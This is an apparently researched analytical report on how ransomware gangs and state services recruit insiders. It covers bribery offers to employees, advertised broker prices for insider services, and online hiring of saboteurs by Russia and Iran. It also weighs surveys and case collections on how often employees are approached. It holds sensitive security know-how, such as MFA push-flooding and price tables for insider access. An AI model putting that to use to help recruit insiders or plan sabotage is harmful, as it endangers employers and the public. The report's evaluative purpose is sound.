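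Syndicate tried to ease this doubt by offering a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000, through a crime forum, which he said was the least Tidy would receive. The Tesla employee had asked for nearly as much in advance, and his recruiters had refused. But the forum would hold the deposit, so the employee would have to trust a site run for criminals. Tidy never took up the offer, so it is unclear whether the group would have paid.

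The group knew little about its target. Tidy had no high-level access to the BBC's systems, and he still isn't sure Syndicate knew he was a reporter. After three days he stalled so that he could speak to the BBC's security team. The group lost patience and flooded his phone with login requests, apparently hoping he would approve one by mistake. The BBC disconnected him from its systems as a precaution. Syndicate apologised, said the team had been testing the login page, and kept the offer open. When Tidy didn't reply for a few days, Syndicate deleted his own account.

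If an employee hesitates over a bribe, the recruiter may try to hack his account instead, and this may succeed even if he would never have agreed to help. Reporting the offer early is therefore more valuable, because the security team can protect the account before the recruiter changes tactics.

Syndicate also claimed that insiders had helped Medusa attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Tidy does not confirm this, and Syndicate had the same reason as Kriuchkov to exaggerate his success.

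*Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), by Coveware, a firm that helps ransomware victims, treats the offer as a departure from how most groups work. Only 23% of the victims in Coveware's cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, a record low. Coveware argues that falling profits push groups towards large companies, whose better defences make bribery worthwhile. The argument makes sense, but one approach to a reporter is weak evidence that groups have changed their methods.

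A share of the ransom is also less attractive to the employee when few victims pay. The average payment in Coveware's cases that quarter was $376,941, and 15% of that is about $56,500. If only 23% of victims pay, the expected value of the share falls to about $13,000, even if the group always keeps its word. The typical victim in these cases had a few hundred employees, so an attack on the BBC could bring in far more. But Coveware finds that large companies increasingly refuse to pay.

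The value of a percentage offer also varies by quarter. By the end of 2025 the average ransom payment had risen to $591,988, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*. An employee who accepts a percentage takes on much of the gang's business risk as well as the risk of prison.

### Employees who said yes

In December 2021, one of a company's longest-serving employees answered a post on a hacking forum that offered cash for access to corporate networks. *Insider Threat Indicators and Detection* (2022), by the investigations firm Kroll, says that a ransomware group had recruited the employee. It doesn't give the company's industry, the price or the outcome. The case still shows that an advertisement can reach an employee willing to reply, even one with long service. But this employee was already reading a hacking forum, and may have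 been far more willing than a colleague who received an unsolicited offer.

*Insider Threats* (2026), by Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, includes two more cases in its review of 2025. In one, a contractor for a cryptocurrency firm sold customer data and recruited colleagues to help. The scheme exposed the data of 69,000 customers, and 300 employees were dismissed. Flashpoint does not name the firm, but the details match the breach at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, in which criminals bribed customer-support agents.

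The 300 dismissals don't show how many people took bribes, because an employer that can't tell who was involved may dismiss a whole team. Even so, the scheme spread through colleagues, as Fahd's had at AT&T.

Flashpoint does not name the company in the other case either, but the details match CrowdStrike, an American security company. The company dismissed an employee who had shared screenshots of internal dashboards with a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Flashpoint mentions no payment and does not make clear who contacted whom, so the employee may have volunteered. Sharing screenshots is also a much smaller act than running ransomware.

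NCC Group also points to two security professionals who pleaded guilty in December 2025 to taking part in attacks with the ransomware group BlackCat. Computer Weekly reports that they had worked in incident response and ransom negotiation. They apparently joined as attackers, so their case is weak evidence of whether an ordinary employee would sell access to an employer's systems.

### What brokers offer and what they charge

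Some recruiters find insiders through a broker who already knows employees willing to sell a service. The broker takes a cut or a fee. Nisos' *The Insider Threat Digital Recruitment Marketplace* (2025) found people using the same advertisement to sell insiders' services and to recruit more insiders. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, which draws on two years of monitoring, also describes escrow services, referral bonuses and continuing partnerships.

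A broker can make both sides safer. The buyer gets someone with a record of delivering, and the employee deals with someone who wants repeat business and so has a reason to make sure the employee is paid. People who would distrust a stranger's promise may therefore be more likely to accept, although one more criminal then knows the employee's secret.

Advertised prices vary with the job. The prices below come from Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* and from ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*, which reports figures from TrendAI's full study.

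| What the employee would do | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Give one-time access or specific information | Typically $3,000–$15,000 | Check Point |
| Help with SIM swaps | As much as $10,000–$15,000 | Check Point |
| Help from inside a cloud provider | Up to $10,000 | Check Point |
| Help with customs checks or shipments | $500–$5,000 | Check Point |
| Lift a ban on a social media account | $1,000–$7,000 | ITPro |
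| Upload tracking information at FedEx | $1,000 a day | ITPro |

Check Point gives examples without saying how many advertisements it read or how it chose them, so its ranges may leave out lower or more typical offers. Advertised payments can also be much higher than what employees receive. The one for SIM swaps is at least five times what Carter's group typically paid. Some advertisers may have had unusually rich victims in mind, but a high figure also attracts replies. The DemonWare sender, for example, reduced the offer of a million as soon as somebody answered.

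A fixed price also doesn't determine who takes the risk. In 2021 a new ransomware group called BlackMatter offered $3,000 to $100,000 for access to large companies' networks, in a post that KrebsOnSecurity reproduces. The group would inspect the access before deciding whether to take it, so an employee who offered access on those terms would have committed the crime before knowing whether he had a buyer.

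These prices also don't show how many employees are willing to take a bribe. A recruiter may keep posting because many people reply or because nobody does. Posts by people who claim to be insiders may not be reliable evidence of supply either, because the seller may be a swindler with no access or a hacker passing off a stolen login as an insider's. Several brokers may also advertise the same employee.

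Flashpoint separately ranks the industries whose insiders advertise and the industries that criminals ask for. Telecom ranks first for advertisements and third for requests, while technology ranks fourth for advertisements and first for requests. Criminals thus seem more eager to recruit technology staff than those staff are to sell their help, at least in public. This might be because technology staff are better paid or prefer to sell through private contacts.

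### Why the counts differ so much

BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports that the monitoring company NordStellar found 25 posts seeking insiders in twelve months. Flashpoint counted 91,321 such posts in 2025.

The two companies counted different things. NordStellar counted unique dark web posts by people seeking insiders, often at social media or cryptocurrency companies. Flashpoint also included advertisements by insiders and discussions among criminals, and found much of the activity on Telegram. The posts Flashpoint counted came from 17,612 people, who wrote about five each on average, so repeated advertisements may account for some of the total.

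Flashpoint also reports an average of 1,162 posts a month, which doesn't match its total of 91,321 posts in a year, or about 7,600 a month. The lower figure fits a smaller set of 12,783 posts spread over the eleven months to late November. Flashpoint's analysts considered these posts, about one in seven of the total, specific or worrying enough to be notable.

Cybersixgill's *Your Co-Workers May Be Literal Partners in Crime* reports "hundreds of posts" in a year from criminals seeking insiders, a number between the two. ZeroFox repeats Flashpoint's count of 91,321, so its figure is not a separate finding.

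There is stronger evidence that a market exists than that it is growing. Nisos reports a rapid increase in insider activity between 2019 and 2024 but does not give the number of posts in either year. It also says that its own investigations for clients increased just as fast, and more investigation usually finds more activity. TrendAI says the market has become more organised over two years, but this could happen without more employees taking part.

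Differences in what these companies counted probably explain more of the gap between their numbers than salesmanship does. Nearly all of them sell monitoring or other security services, so they gain when employers worry about insiders, but that is also true of NordStellar, which published the smallest number.

None of these counts shows how many employees were approached, because thousands of employees, or none, might read a single Telegram post. NordStellar adds that criminals usually recruit by contacting particular employees privately, as Medusa did with Tidy. Those messages would go uncounted unless the employee told somebody.

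### How ransomware usually gets in

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year, and its list of causes has no category for insiders. Respondents attributed 26% of the attacks to malicious email, 24% to phishing, 23% to compromised credentials and 18% to software vulnerabilities. Guessed passwords and downloads accounted for most of the rest. If bribed employees were behind many ransomware attacks, one might expect victims to discover this when they investigate.

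Coveware found a similar pattern in its own cases. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers got in through remote access in more than half of the incidents it handled, often with stolen logins or old accounts that nobody had closed. Coveware also doesn't report what share of incidents involved insiders.

But several of these categories could include attacks that a bribed employee helped with. If he opened an attachment on purpose, the attack would probably be counted under malicious email, and if he sold his password, under compromised credentials. Sophos found that 97% of victims in the credentials group had some form of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code. It suggests that the protection was incomplete or that attackers got around it. An employee could let attackers past it by giving them his code, as Syndicate asked Tidy to do.

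These figures can't show how common bribery is, but they make it hard to believe Finfrock's suspicion that insiders help in the vast majority of ransomware cases. Attackers can exploit a software vulnerability without an accomplice, and Coveware links one such flaw to a record number of attacks by the group Akira in July and August 2025. Stolen logins are also plentiful. Criminals with these options would prefer bribery only if it were unusually easy or reliable, and Medusa's four-day exchange with a reporter was not easy or reliable.

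### Few offers concern control systems

LockBit, Lapsus$, Medusa and the DemonWare sender all wanted network access or someone to run malware. None asked for an operator or for help with pumps, breakers or other equipment. Utilities, energy and transport are also missing from Flashpoint's lists of the four industries with the most insider advertising.

TrendAI examined industrial and energy companies separately and found that they seemed to be the least affected. Most of the recruitment it saw there was for payment-card fraud. Criminals wanted petrol-station and shop employees to let them attach card-copying devices to payment terminals. A count of "energy-sector insiders" could therefore consist largely of retail staff.

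Ransomware groups do attack industrial companies, which suffered 29% of the attacks that NCC Group recorded in December 2025. TrendAI's *Mapping the Criminal Economy Targeting Critical Infrastructure* found 3,178 listings of industrial, energy and manufacturing victims on ransomware groups' websites between January 2024 and June 2026, 78% of them manufacturers. Extortionists can stop a factory by locking its office computers, so they may not need help from the people who run the machines.

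Criminals trade access to control systems. In the same study, 6.6% of the records of access for sale mentioned such systems, and sellers advertised the connection as a premium feature. But the most common ways in were remote-access gateways, remote desktop software and stolen logins, and insiders were not among the top categories. One seller asked $25 for access to a Thai manufacturer's production system. At that price, a buyer has little reason to bribe an employee. However, a cheap listing may be worthless, and a buyer who can connect to a control system still lacks an operator's knowledge of how to use it.

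The lack of public offers to operators is weaker evidence that there are no private ones. TrendAI finds that sellers handle access to energy companies and utilities more discreetly than other access, and charge more for it. It also rarely saw government insiders on the market, and suggests that recruiters may be moving deals with them to private channels. The same could be true of control-room staff. Anyone who wanted to stop a town's water would have a strong reason not to advertise for help, because a post naming the utility could alert its security team and the police.

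## Saboteurs hired online by intelligence services

Recruiters linked to Russia have advertised openly for saboteurs. In 2023 and 2024, a Telegram channel called Grey Zone, which had more than 500,000 subscribers, published at least eight posts urging people in Europe to join the fight against Ukraine's Western supporters. The posts directed anyone interested to write to a user called Privet Bot. They addressed the general public, not the staff of any particular company.

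Iran has also recruited Israelis over Telegram. In both campaigns, a handler sets tasks and arranges payment by message, and may never meet the recruit. These cases are the best available evidence on whether people will commit serious crimes for someone they know only online. They are weaker evidence about insiders, because few of the recruits seem to have worked at the places they attacked.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

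In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young cocaine dealer in Leicester, joined a Telegram channel for supporters of the Wagner Group, a Russian military company that came under direct state control that month. He soon began exchanging messages with two profiles, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe what followed.

Earl's first completed job for Wagner was an arson attack on a warehouse in Leyton, east London, used by firms that shipped aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in Croydon. Reeves asked Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college, who brought in two more men. Late on 20 March 2024, one of them lit petrol around the building while Mensah streamed the fire to Earl. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and endangered people in nearby flats, but nobody was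 hurt.

Only Earl dealt with the anonymous profiles. The men at the warehouse had heard about the job from people they knew, as Fahd's later recruits at AT&T probably did. By recruiting Earl, a stranger, Wagner also gained the use of his contacts and their friends.

Earl was due £9,000 but received less because he had acted early, without his handler's approval, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. The judge adds that his principals criticised the clumsy work. Earl told a psychiatrist that he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves said he was expecting £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, more than twice Earl's fee. Unless some of these figures are wrong, someone was always going to go unpaid. LBC reports that the court heard the arsonists were never paid.

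Earl knew he was working for Russian interests. The others did not know this on the night of the fire, and Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". Learning the truth later did not deter Reeves or Mensah. Earl's next task was to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. Reeves, who by then knew about Wagner, asked Mensah to find someone for an explosion. The judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to get the money he felt he was owed. If so, he kept talking to Earl because he had not been paid.

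Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and the last of the arsonists in August. The judge does not explain how they traced Earl. Ashton Evans, a drug customer, knew about the fire in advance and had agreed a price of £25,000 for the Mayfair attack. He did not tell the police, even after he read about Earl's arrest, and a jury convicted him of failing to disclose what he knew. Earl received 17 years in custody and six more on licence.

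His barrister argued that Wagner had groomed him with a Russian-language chatbot, Three FM reported. The judge rejected the grooming claim and blamed "simple and ugly greed". She called Privet Bot a profile and made no finding about how much of the conversation was automated.

Reeves had a job at Gatwick airport at the time. According to the judge, nobody asked him for anything connected with it, and whoever ran the Wagner profiles may not have known about it. Another of Earl's contacts claimed to serve in the British armed forces and offered to get whatever information Earl's superiors wanted, within limits. Nobody has established whether he was telling the truth. An offer sent to strangers can reach insiders by accident, and a recruiter could identify them by asking each person where they worked.

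### Israelis paid by Iranian handlers

A court sentenced Fares Abu al-Hija to four and a half years in prison for spying for Iran (Glikman, 2026, *Israeli jailed 4.5 years for spying for Iran*). He took instructions from a Telegram user called "Martin", for whom he hid phones and photographed sites. The tasks escalated until he travelled to the home of Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister, where the authorities arrested him. He had earned about $3,600, and he suspected whom he was working for but did not ask.

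In late 2024, Alexander Granovsky sprayed anti-government slogans, burned nine cars and scouted the neighbourhood of another former defence minister, Benny Gantz. Harari's *Precedent-setting sentence for man who worked for Iran* (2026) reports that he also filmed power stations and knew that the agent paying him was hostile. He was paid thousands of dollars, and in September 2026 he was sentenced to 13.5 years in prison. The Times of Israel's *Man given 13.5 years in jail for spying for Iran* reports that prosecutors called it the harshest sentence yet for working for Iran. The case shows an interest in electricity infrastructure but not the use of an insider, since filming a power station from outside requires no pass or login.

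New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis were recruited via Telegram to spy for Iran* cites Haaretz's view that most detainees were "clueless" and believed they had answered ordinary job offers. One had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it. Small errands like this let a handler find out who follows instructions before asking them to commit a crime. Nearly all the detainees earned a few hundred dollars at most, and none had access to classified information.

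Handlers often demand video as proof of a job, but a recruit can stage it when the handler is not there to watch. Muhammad Taha, from East Jerusalem, admitted sending an Iranian agent, through a middleman, a video that supposedly showed a grenade attack on a Jewish home. The house was actually an empty one in a Palestinian village. A power cut would be much harder to fake, since the handler could check for it in the news.

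Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, says it thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents in 2025 and that prosecutors indicted 25 people, according to The Jerusalem Post. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives that total for the period since October 2023 and mentions a 14-year-old among the accused. Nobody has published the number of Israelis who received a message and ignored it. One commentator told Iran International that even a 1% success rate from a thousand messages would be worth it to Tehran, but he used that figure as an illustration and not as a measured acceptance rate.

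### What the European figures cover

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC keep a dataset of sabotage in Europe that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive. Recruits often started with simple jobs for very small sums, then took on bigger jobs for more pay. About a quarter had a criminal record.

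Many recruits already knew their recruiter. Friends played a crucial part in recruiting the youngest, and Ukrainian refugees from areas that Russia now occupies commonly received the first message from someone they had known before the war. Reading the dataset as a count of online recruitment would therefore overstate how many people said yes to a complete stranger.

ICCT gives no breakdown by sector and does not say how many perpetrators worked at their targets. It describes attacks on railways, including one in November 2025 in which three Ukrainians blew up track in eastern Poland and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. The number of employees among the perpetrators must be fairly small, because about half came from abroad to carry out an attack and left straight afterwards. These travellers usually earned a few hundred euros. Payments across the dataset ranged from a few euros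 for graffiti to "substantial sums" for attempts on critical infrastructure, according to DW's account of the researchers' first report.

That report covered 110 incidents, of which the saboteurs carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. These figures may overstate the saboteurs' success rate, because intelligence services often keep quiet about plots they stop. The increase from 110 to 151 is also a poor measure of growth, since 29 of the 41 additions were older incidents that researchers had newly identified. bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) reports a steep rise from 2023 to 2024 in a separate count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

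It is often hard to prove that Russia was behind an incident. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators, according to ICCT. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, marks some events as "suspected Russian activity", but its *Testing the waters* (2025) warns that the tag does not attribute them to Russia. A recruit who has only exchanged messages with a handler knows only what the handler chose to tell him, so his confession can't settle who was responsible. The judge in Earl's case had stronger evidence of Russian involvement, including the Wagner channels and the advertisements that named Privet Bot.

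Researchers and courts can also disagree about a saboteur's motive. ICCT lists Earl among its 26 "believers", but the judge thought his support for Russia might have been role play.

### Railway and energy workers in Ukraine

The cases closest to remote recruitment of infrastructure insiders are Ukraine's prosecutions of people who worked for energy companies and the railway. Nearly everything known about them comes from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which is a party to the war and publicises its successes.

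An IT specialist at Ukrenergo, Ukraine's state electricity grid operator, allegedly gave Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) the coordinates of energy sites in Kyiv for drone strikes. He was also preparing to reveal the locations of the company's backup data centres, according to Kryzhnyi (2025), in *Ukraine's Security Service exposes mole in power company*. He received instructions through a relative, a former leader of a banned pro-Kremlin party who now works with the Russian services. He was still a suspect at the time of that report.

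The FSB reached a security guard at an energy company in Zaporizhzhia through his daughter, who lives in Moscow, according to UA.News' *An FSB agent who was planning terrorist attacks in Zaporizhzhia was sentenced*. It is unclear whether she persuaded him or the FSB coerced him by threatening her. The information he gave was unrelated to electricity: he reported where military vehicles parked. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

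Russian military intelligence found one man through Telegram, where he had been posting pro-Kremlin messages. After recruiting the 28-year-old electrical college graduate, his handler told him to get a job at a Zaporizhzhia energy company. There he used work trips to report on damaged substations and their repair, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *СБУ*. He too received 15 years. A recruiter who cannot find a willing employee can instead look for a sympathiser with the right diploma and have him apply. Checking applicants' public posts might have kept this man from being hired.

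Published accounts of two other cases do not explain how recruitment began. A track worker for the state railway noted air-defence positions during maintenance trips near Kharkiv and had opened a cryptocurrency wallet, hoping to be paid (*Railway worker who adjusted shelling of Kharkiv region on FSB orders sentenced*). Interfax-Ukraine reports that a former employee of the Rivne nuclear plant tried to attach a tracking device to a pylon to guide a drone attack. He had worked in the plant's supply and maintenance services.

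None of these five is accused of misusing a control system or personally damaging his employer's equipment. Russia could strike Ukrainian substations from the air, so it needed employees mainly for what they could see. An attacker who could not do that would have to ask more of them. In the three cases where the recruitment route is known, two of the men had family connections to their recruiters and the third took his job on instructions, so none was an existing industry employee won over by a stranger.

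### Cheap sabotage by outsiders

The people handlers hired to attack Ukrainian infrastructure directly mostly had no inside access. In December 2024, two men set off a bomb under a railway line in the Khmelnytskyi region as a freight train approached. UNN's *Railway track blown up in Khmelnytskyi region* reports that one had deserted from the army, the other was addicted to drugs, and both had been looking for easy money on Telegram. The driver stopped the train. UA.News' *In the Khmelnytskyi region, two saboteurs were sentenced to 15 years* reports that the bomb damaged one rail and two sleepers, and that repairs cost nearly 91,000 hryvnias (roughly $2,200). Each man was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

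The SBU removed a lift mechanic's home-made devices from a track before they could derail a train, according to LB.ua's *В Україні до 15 років тюрми засудили агента ФСБ* (2026). The article's headline links him to the FSB, but its text links him to military intelligence. The SBU also caught an unemployed man in Kropyvnytskyi while he was waiting for instructions on how to burn a substation, Interfax-Ukraine reports. In Cherkasy, another unemployed man set fire to railway signalling cabinets in February 2026, and a court has since sentenced him to 15 years (UA.News, *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment*, 2026).

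Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. In October 2026 the FSB said that courts had jailed 39 people, the youngest born in 2010, for burning transport, aviation and communications equipment and planning railway sabotage on Ukrainian orders. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄安全局：39名纵火和策划破坏铁路的犯罪分子获刑最高26年* (2026) reports the FSB's claim that recruiters in quick-money Telegram groups promise high pay and help with escape but never deliver. The FSB has an interest in saying this because it may deter recruits. The Leyton arsonists' experience supports the claim, but many of the Israeli recruits and at least some of the European ones were paid.

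Outsiders can sometimes do real harm. A Russian court sentenced Artem Prokopets to 15 years for attacks on three transformers around St Petersburg, which it said he had carried out for cryptocurrency on orders from the SBU (*In St Petersburg, Ukrainian national has been sentenced to 15 years*). Several districts lost power after one attack. The power company blamed a technical fault at the time, so either it concealed sabotage or the court's account of the attack was wrong. Prokopets reportedly pleaded guilty, but a Ukrainian's guilty plea in a wartime Russian court is not strong evidence.

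Germany's unsolved cases suggest that many recruits were never caught, unless a good number of those incidents were accidents or ordinary vandalism. The work may therefore be less risky for recruits than the long list of arrests suggests.

The bargain is better for the handler. The damage was worth about 300 times Earl's €5,000, and Wagner lost a Telegram contact when he was arrested. Such recruits are cheap and much easier to replace than a recruited operator, so a handler can accept that most of their work will be crude, provided the target stands in the open, as railway tracks, transformers and warehouses do.

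## Surveys and case collections on how often employees are approached

Court records and criminals' advertisements leave out nearly all the employees who received an offer and ignored it. Surveys can reach some of them, or at least their bosses. The most quoted figures come from two surveys that the polling company Pulse ran for Hitachi ID (now Bravura Security), which sells password and access software. In September 2021, 48% of the executives Pulse questioned said ransomware attackers had approached them or their employees. By early January 2022, the figure was 65%.

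### What Pulse asked the executives

Pulse questioned 100 IT and security executives in North America for each survey. In the September survey, 73% worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees (Byrd, *Survey*, 2021). In the later survey, every company had more than 5,000 employees, and 62% had more than 10,000 (Hitachi ID, *The Rising Insider Threat*, 2022).

The September question was "Have you or your employees been approached directly to assist in planning ransomware attacks?" An executive at a company with 10,000 employees could truthfully answer yes if one colleague had received one email. The percentages therefore describe companies rather than individual employees, and Brook (2022) reports them that way in *Ransomware Groups Turning to Insiders to Help with Attacks*.

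Many others misreported the figures as a share of employees. Hitachi ID itself claimed that attackers had approached nearly half of "employees and leaders" in a press release that MarTech Series reprinted as *Hackers Have Approached Employees from Nearly 50% of Businesses*. Security Magazine repeated the claim, and Sims made the same mistake with the later figure in *Most North American executives and employees have been asked to assist*. If 48% of employees had received such offers, attackers would have contacted at least 350,000 people at the 73 largest organisations alone.

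The rise from 48% to 65% is also doubtful. Bravura Security's *The Rising Insider Threat* calls it a 17% increase, though it is 17 percentage points, or about a third more companies. Between the two surveys, Pulse dropped "directly" from the question and replaced "planning" with "aiding", so that more kinds of contact would count. Neither version set a time limit, so the results, taken literally, mean that a third of the companies that had not said yes in September received their first offer, or first heard of one, in roughly the next three months. The looser question and the different set of executives are a likelier explanation.

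Hitachi ID had an interest in a high number, but even its spokesperson told SC Media's *Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?* that the 48% had caught the company's attention because it was so high. Jon DiMaggio, an expert in the same article, asked why there were not many more arrests if the figure was right, and suspected that it reflected executives' perceptions. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future said he had not seen a big increase in ransomware attacks that began with an insider, and wanted a second survey before believing the result. The follow-up survey was weak confirmation because it had the same sponsor and covered the same kind of executive.

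DiMaggio's objection is strongest against approaches like the one at Tesla, where police could arrest the recruiter. In the later survey, 59% of those who reported an approach said it had come by email. Police can rarely arrest an anonymous sender abroad, so thousands of emails might lead to almost no prosecutions. The DemonWare sender had written to executives at several companies about three weeks before Pulse began its September survey, and anyone who received his message could have answered yes.

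The answers about reporting are harder to believe, because executives mostly learn of an approach when somebody reports it. A survey of executives will therefore nearly always find a high reporting rate. Of the 65 executives who knew of an approach, 67% said somebody had told federal law enforcement, and only 2% said nobody had reported it at all. In MITRE's experiment, by contrast, no more than 39% of employees reported the messages they received.

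Companies that knew of an approach were more likely to have suffered a ransomware attack. About 32 of those 65 had been victims, compared with about six of the other 35. Brook writes that the approached companies became victims even after declining to help, but Pulse did not ask whether anyone had declined or whether the approach came before the attack. Perhaps attackers who failed to recruit an employee found another way in, as Medusa tried to do with the BBC reporter. The attack could also have come first. LockBit put its recruitment message on the screens of companies it had already attacked, and an executive who saw it might have counted it as an approach.

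### From a rate per employee to a rate per company

Even a very low rate per employee can produce a high rate per company. Suppose one employee in 10,000 receives an offer each year, and that offers arrive independently of one another. The chance that a particular employee receives none is 0.9999. The chance that nobody in a company of 10,000 receives one is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.37. The company therefore has a 63% chance of at least one approach that year. In general, for a yearly rate *p* per employee and a company of *n* employees:

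chance of at least one approach = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The same rate of 1 in 10,000 gives very different results for companies of different sizes:

| Employees | Chance of at least one approach in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The same calculation can estimate the share of employees approached from a survey result. If every company in the Pulse surveys had 10,000 employees, a result of 48% would fit a rate of about 1 employee in 15,000, and 65% would fit about 1 in 9,500. These rates cover whatever period the executives had in mind. If that was the previous three years, the yearly rates would be about a third as high.

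The true rate could be much higher than this for two reasons. Executives don't hear of every approach, and if they hear of one in three, the true rate is three times higher. Approaches may also come in batches, as when a sender writes to every manager whose address he can find. If offers always reached ten people in the same company at once, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a company of 10,000 only about a 10% chance of being contacted in a year. A survey result of 65% would then imply a rate ten times higher, near 1 in 950.

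Real figures rise with company size, but less steeply than the formula predicts. CPNI reproduces a 2013 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 12% of British organisations with fewer than 50 staff had experienced misuse of confidential information, compared with 31% of those with more than 250. If the rate per employee were constant, an organisation 20 times as large as one with a 12% chance of misuse would have a 92% chance. Perhaps small organisations suffer more misuse per employee, or large ones notice a smaller share of it. Either way, applying a rate from large companies to a small water utility is risky.

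If about 1 in 10,000 employees were approached each year and recruiters chose them at random, a control room with 20 operators would expect one approach in 500 years. But recruiters who want an operator will not choose at random, and a survey of executives at large companies can't show how often recruiters target operators.

### Would employees sell a password?

Other surveys ask employees what they would do, which is closer to the acceptance rate. In 2016 SailPoint, which sells access-management software, published a survey of 1,000 employees of large organisations in six countries. One in five said they would sell their work passwords to an outsider, up from one in seven a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Of those, 44%, or about 9% of everyone surveyed, said they would do it for less than $1,000.

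Press accounts made the result sound worse. Chew (2016) begins by saying one in five would give up their passwords for the price of a steak dinner, but only some of that fifth named a price below $100.

Saying yes in a survey has no financial or legal consequences. Respondents may have been joking, or thinking of a password that opens nothing important. Others may have hidden their willingness to sell, so the bias could run either way. Advertised prices suggest that the survey overstates how easy it is to buy access. If 9% of employees would sell a login for under $1,000, criminals would have little reason to advertise $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access, unless they never meant to pay it. Some people do sell for under $1,000, however, such as Roque in Brazil, whose first payment was worth roughly $900.

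*One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026), from the British fraud-prevention service Cifas, reports a newer survey. In it, 13% said that in the past 12 months they had sold their login details to a former colleague or knew somebody who had. The title is wrong, because the 13% includes people who had sold nothing. Another Cifas page, *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?*, gives the share of professionals who admit to selling login details as "an eighth (18%)", but an eighth is 12.5%.

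Far more employees know a seller than have sold a login themselves, for the same reason that company rates exceed employee rates. If 1% of employees sold a login last year, and each employee would know if any of 13 colleagues had done so, about 13% of employees would either have sold one or know someone who had. Many other combinations of selling rate and number of colleagues would give the same figure, so the survey can't establish how many people sold a login.

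The sample is better than SailPoint's for British employers. In July 2025, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 2,000 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees (Security Matters, 2025). But the question described a mild version of the offence. The buyer was a former colleague, and the seller believed he was giving harmless one-time access, according to Heaton in *Insider fraud is mostly the people you already hired*. An employee who would sell access to a former colleague might still refuse a ransomware group.

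Even with this mild wording, 75% called the sale completely unjustified and 13% called it justifiable. The share who found it justifiable rose with rank, to 32% of senior managers and 43% of top executives. It was 81% among business owners, which is odd because they would be the victims. But a sample of people who work at large companies probably includes few business owners, so that figure may be based on only a few answers. Heaton also reports that IT and telecom staff were the most tolerant of several kinds of workplace fraud. If that is right, the employees with the most valuable logins may be among the easier ones to persuade, though approving of an act in a survey is very different from doing it. Neither survey included a question about willingness to stop a pump or open a breaker.

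### Who recruited the convicted insiders?

Case collections record what people did, so they avoid the problem of survey answers that have no consequences for the respondent. In figures from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT National Insider Threat Center, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders (14.0%), and 21.3% had colluded with outsiders. These percentages cover only the publicly known US cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse of systems in the centre's collection, so a bank clerk who sold account details counts the same as an engineer who wiped a server. The published figures don't separate infrastructure companies from others or show how many of the 157 committed sabotage. Sabotage was common among the insiders who showed signs of disgruntlement (34 of 51), which fits Boden's case better than bribery.

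In another 123 cases, the researchers could not tell whether the insider had colluded with anyone. Excluding those cases would raise the share who colluded with outsiders to about 24%. Competitors recruited or induced 29 insiders, so at least some recruiting in American cases looks more like Sinovel's approach to the turbine engineer than a criminal gang's.

Recruits make up a larger share of people who stole from the US military. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Department of Defense's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, covers 83 people who took the department's documents or other property without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. The study classifies 47 as volunteers, who offered material to someone, and 24 as recruits, whom someone else approached. The groups overlap because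 a person could be both during a long career.

Recruits made up 29% of the collection, about twice CERT's share. Most of the 83 were serving foreign governments, which employ professionals to find and cultivate sources, so a higher share is unsurprising. The collection still averages less than one convicted recruit a year over 32 years, from one of the largest employers in the world.

Money was the most common motive (40 people), followed by ideology (25). Blackmail, or the fear of it, appeared in five cases. Jaros and colleagues found few signs of debt and concluded that the motive was greed more than financial need. Vetting for unpaid bills would have missed many of these people. Professional setbacks, such as a demotion or a lost security clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 cases, so a recruiter's money may have worked better on someone who already felt wronged.

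There is less British evidence on this point. According to NPSA's *Understanding insider threats*, the government study that put deliberate infiltrators at 6% of insider incidents also counted employees who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. That group includes both people who turned on their own and people recruited by outsiders, so its size doesn't show what share of incidents involved recruitment.

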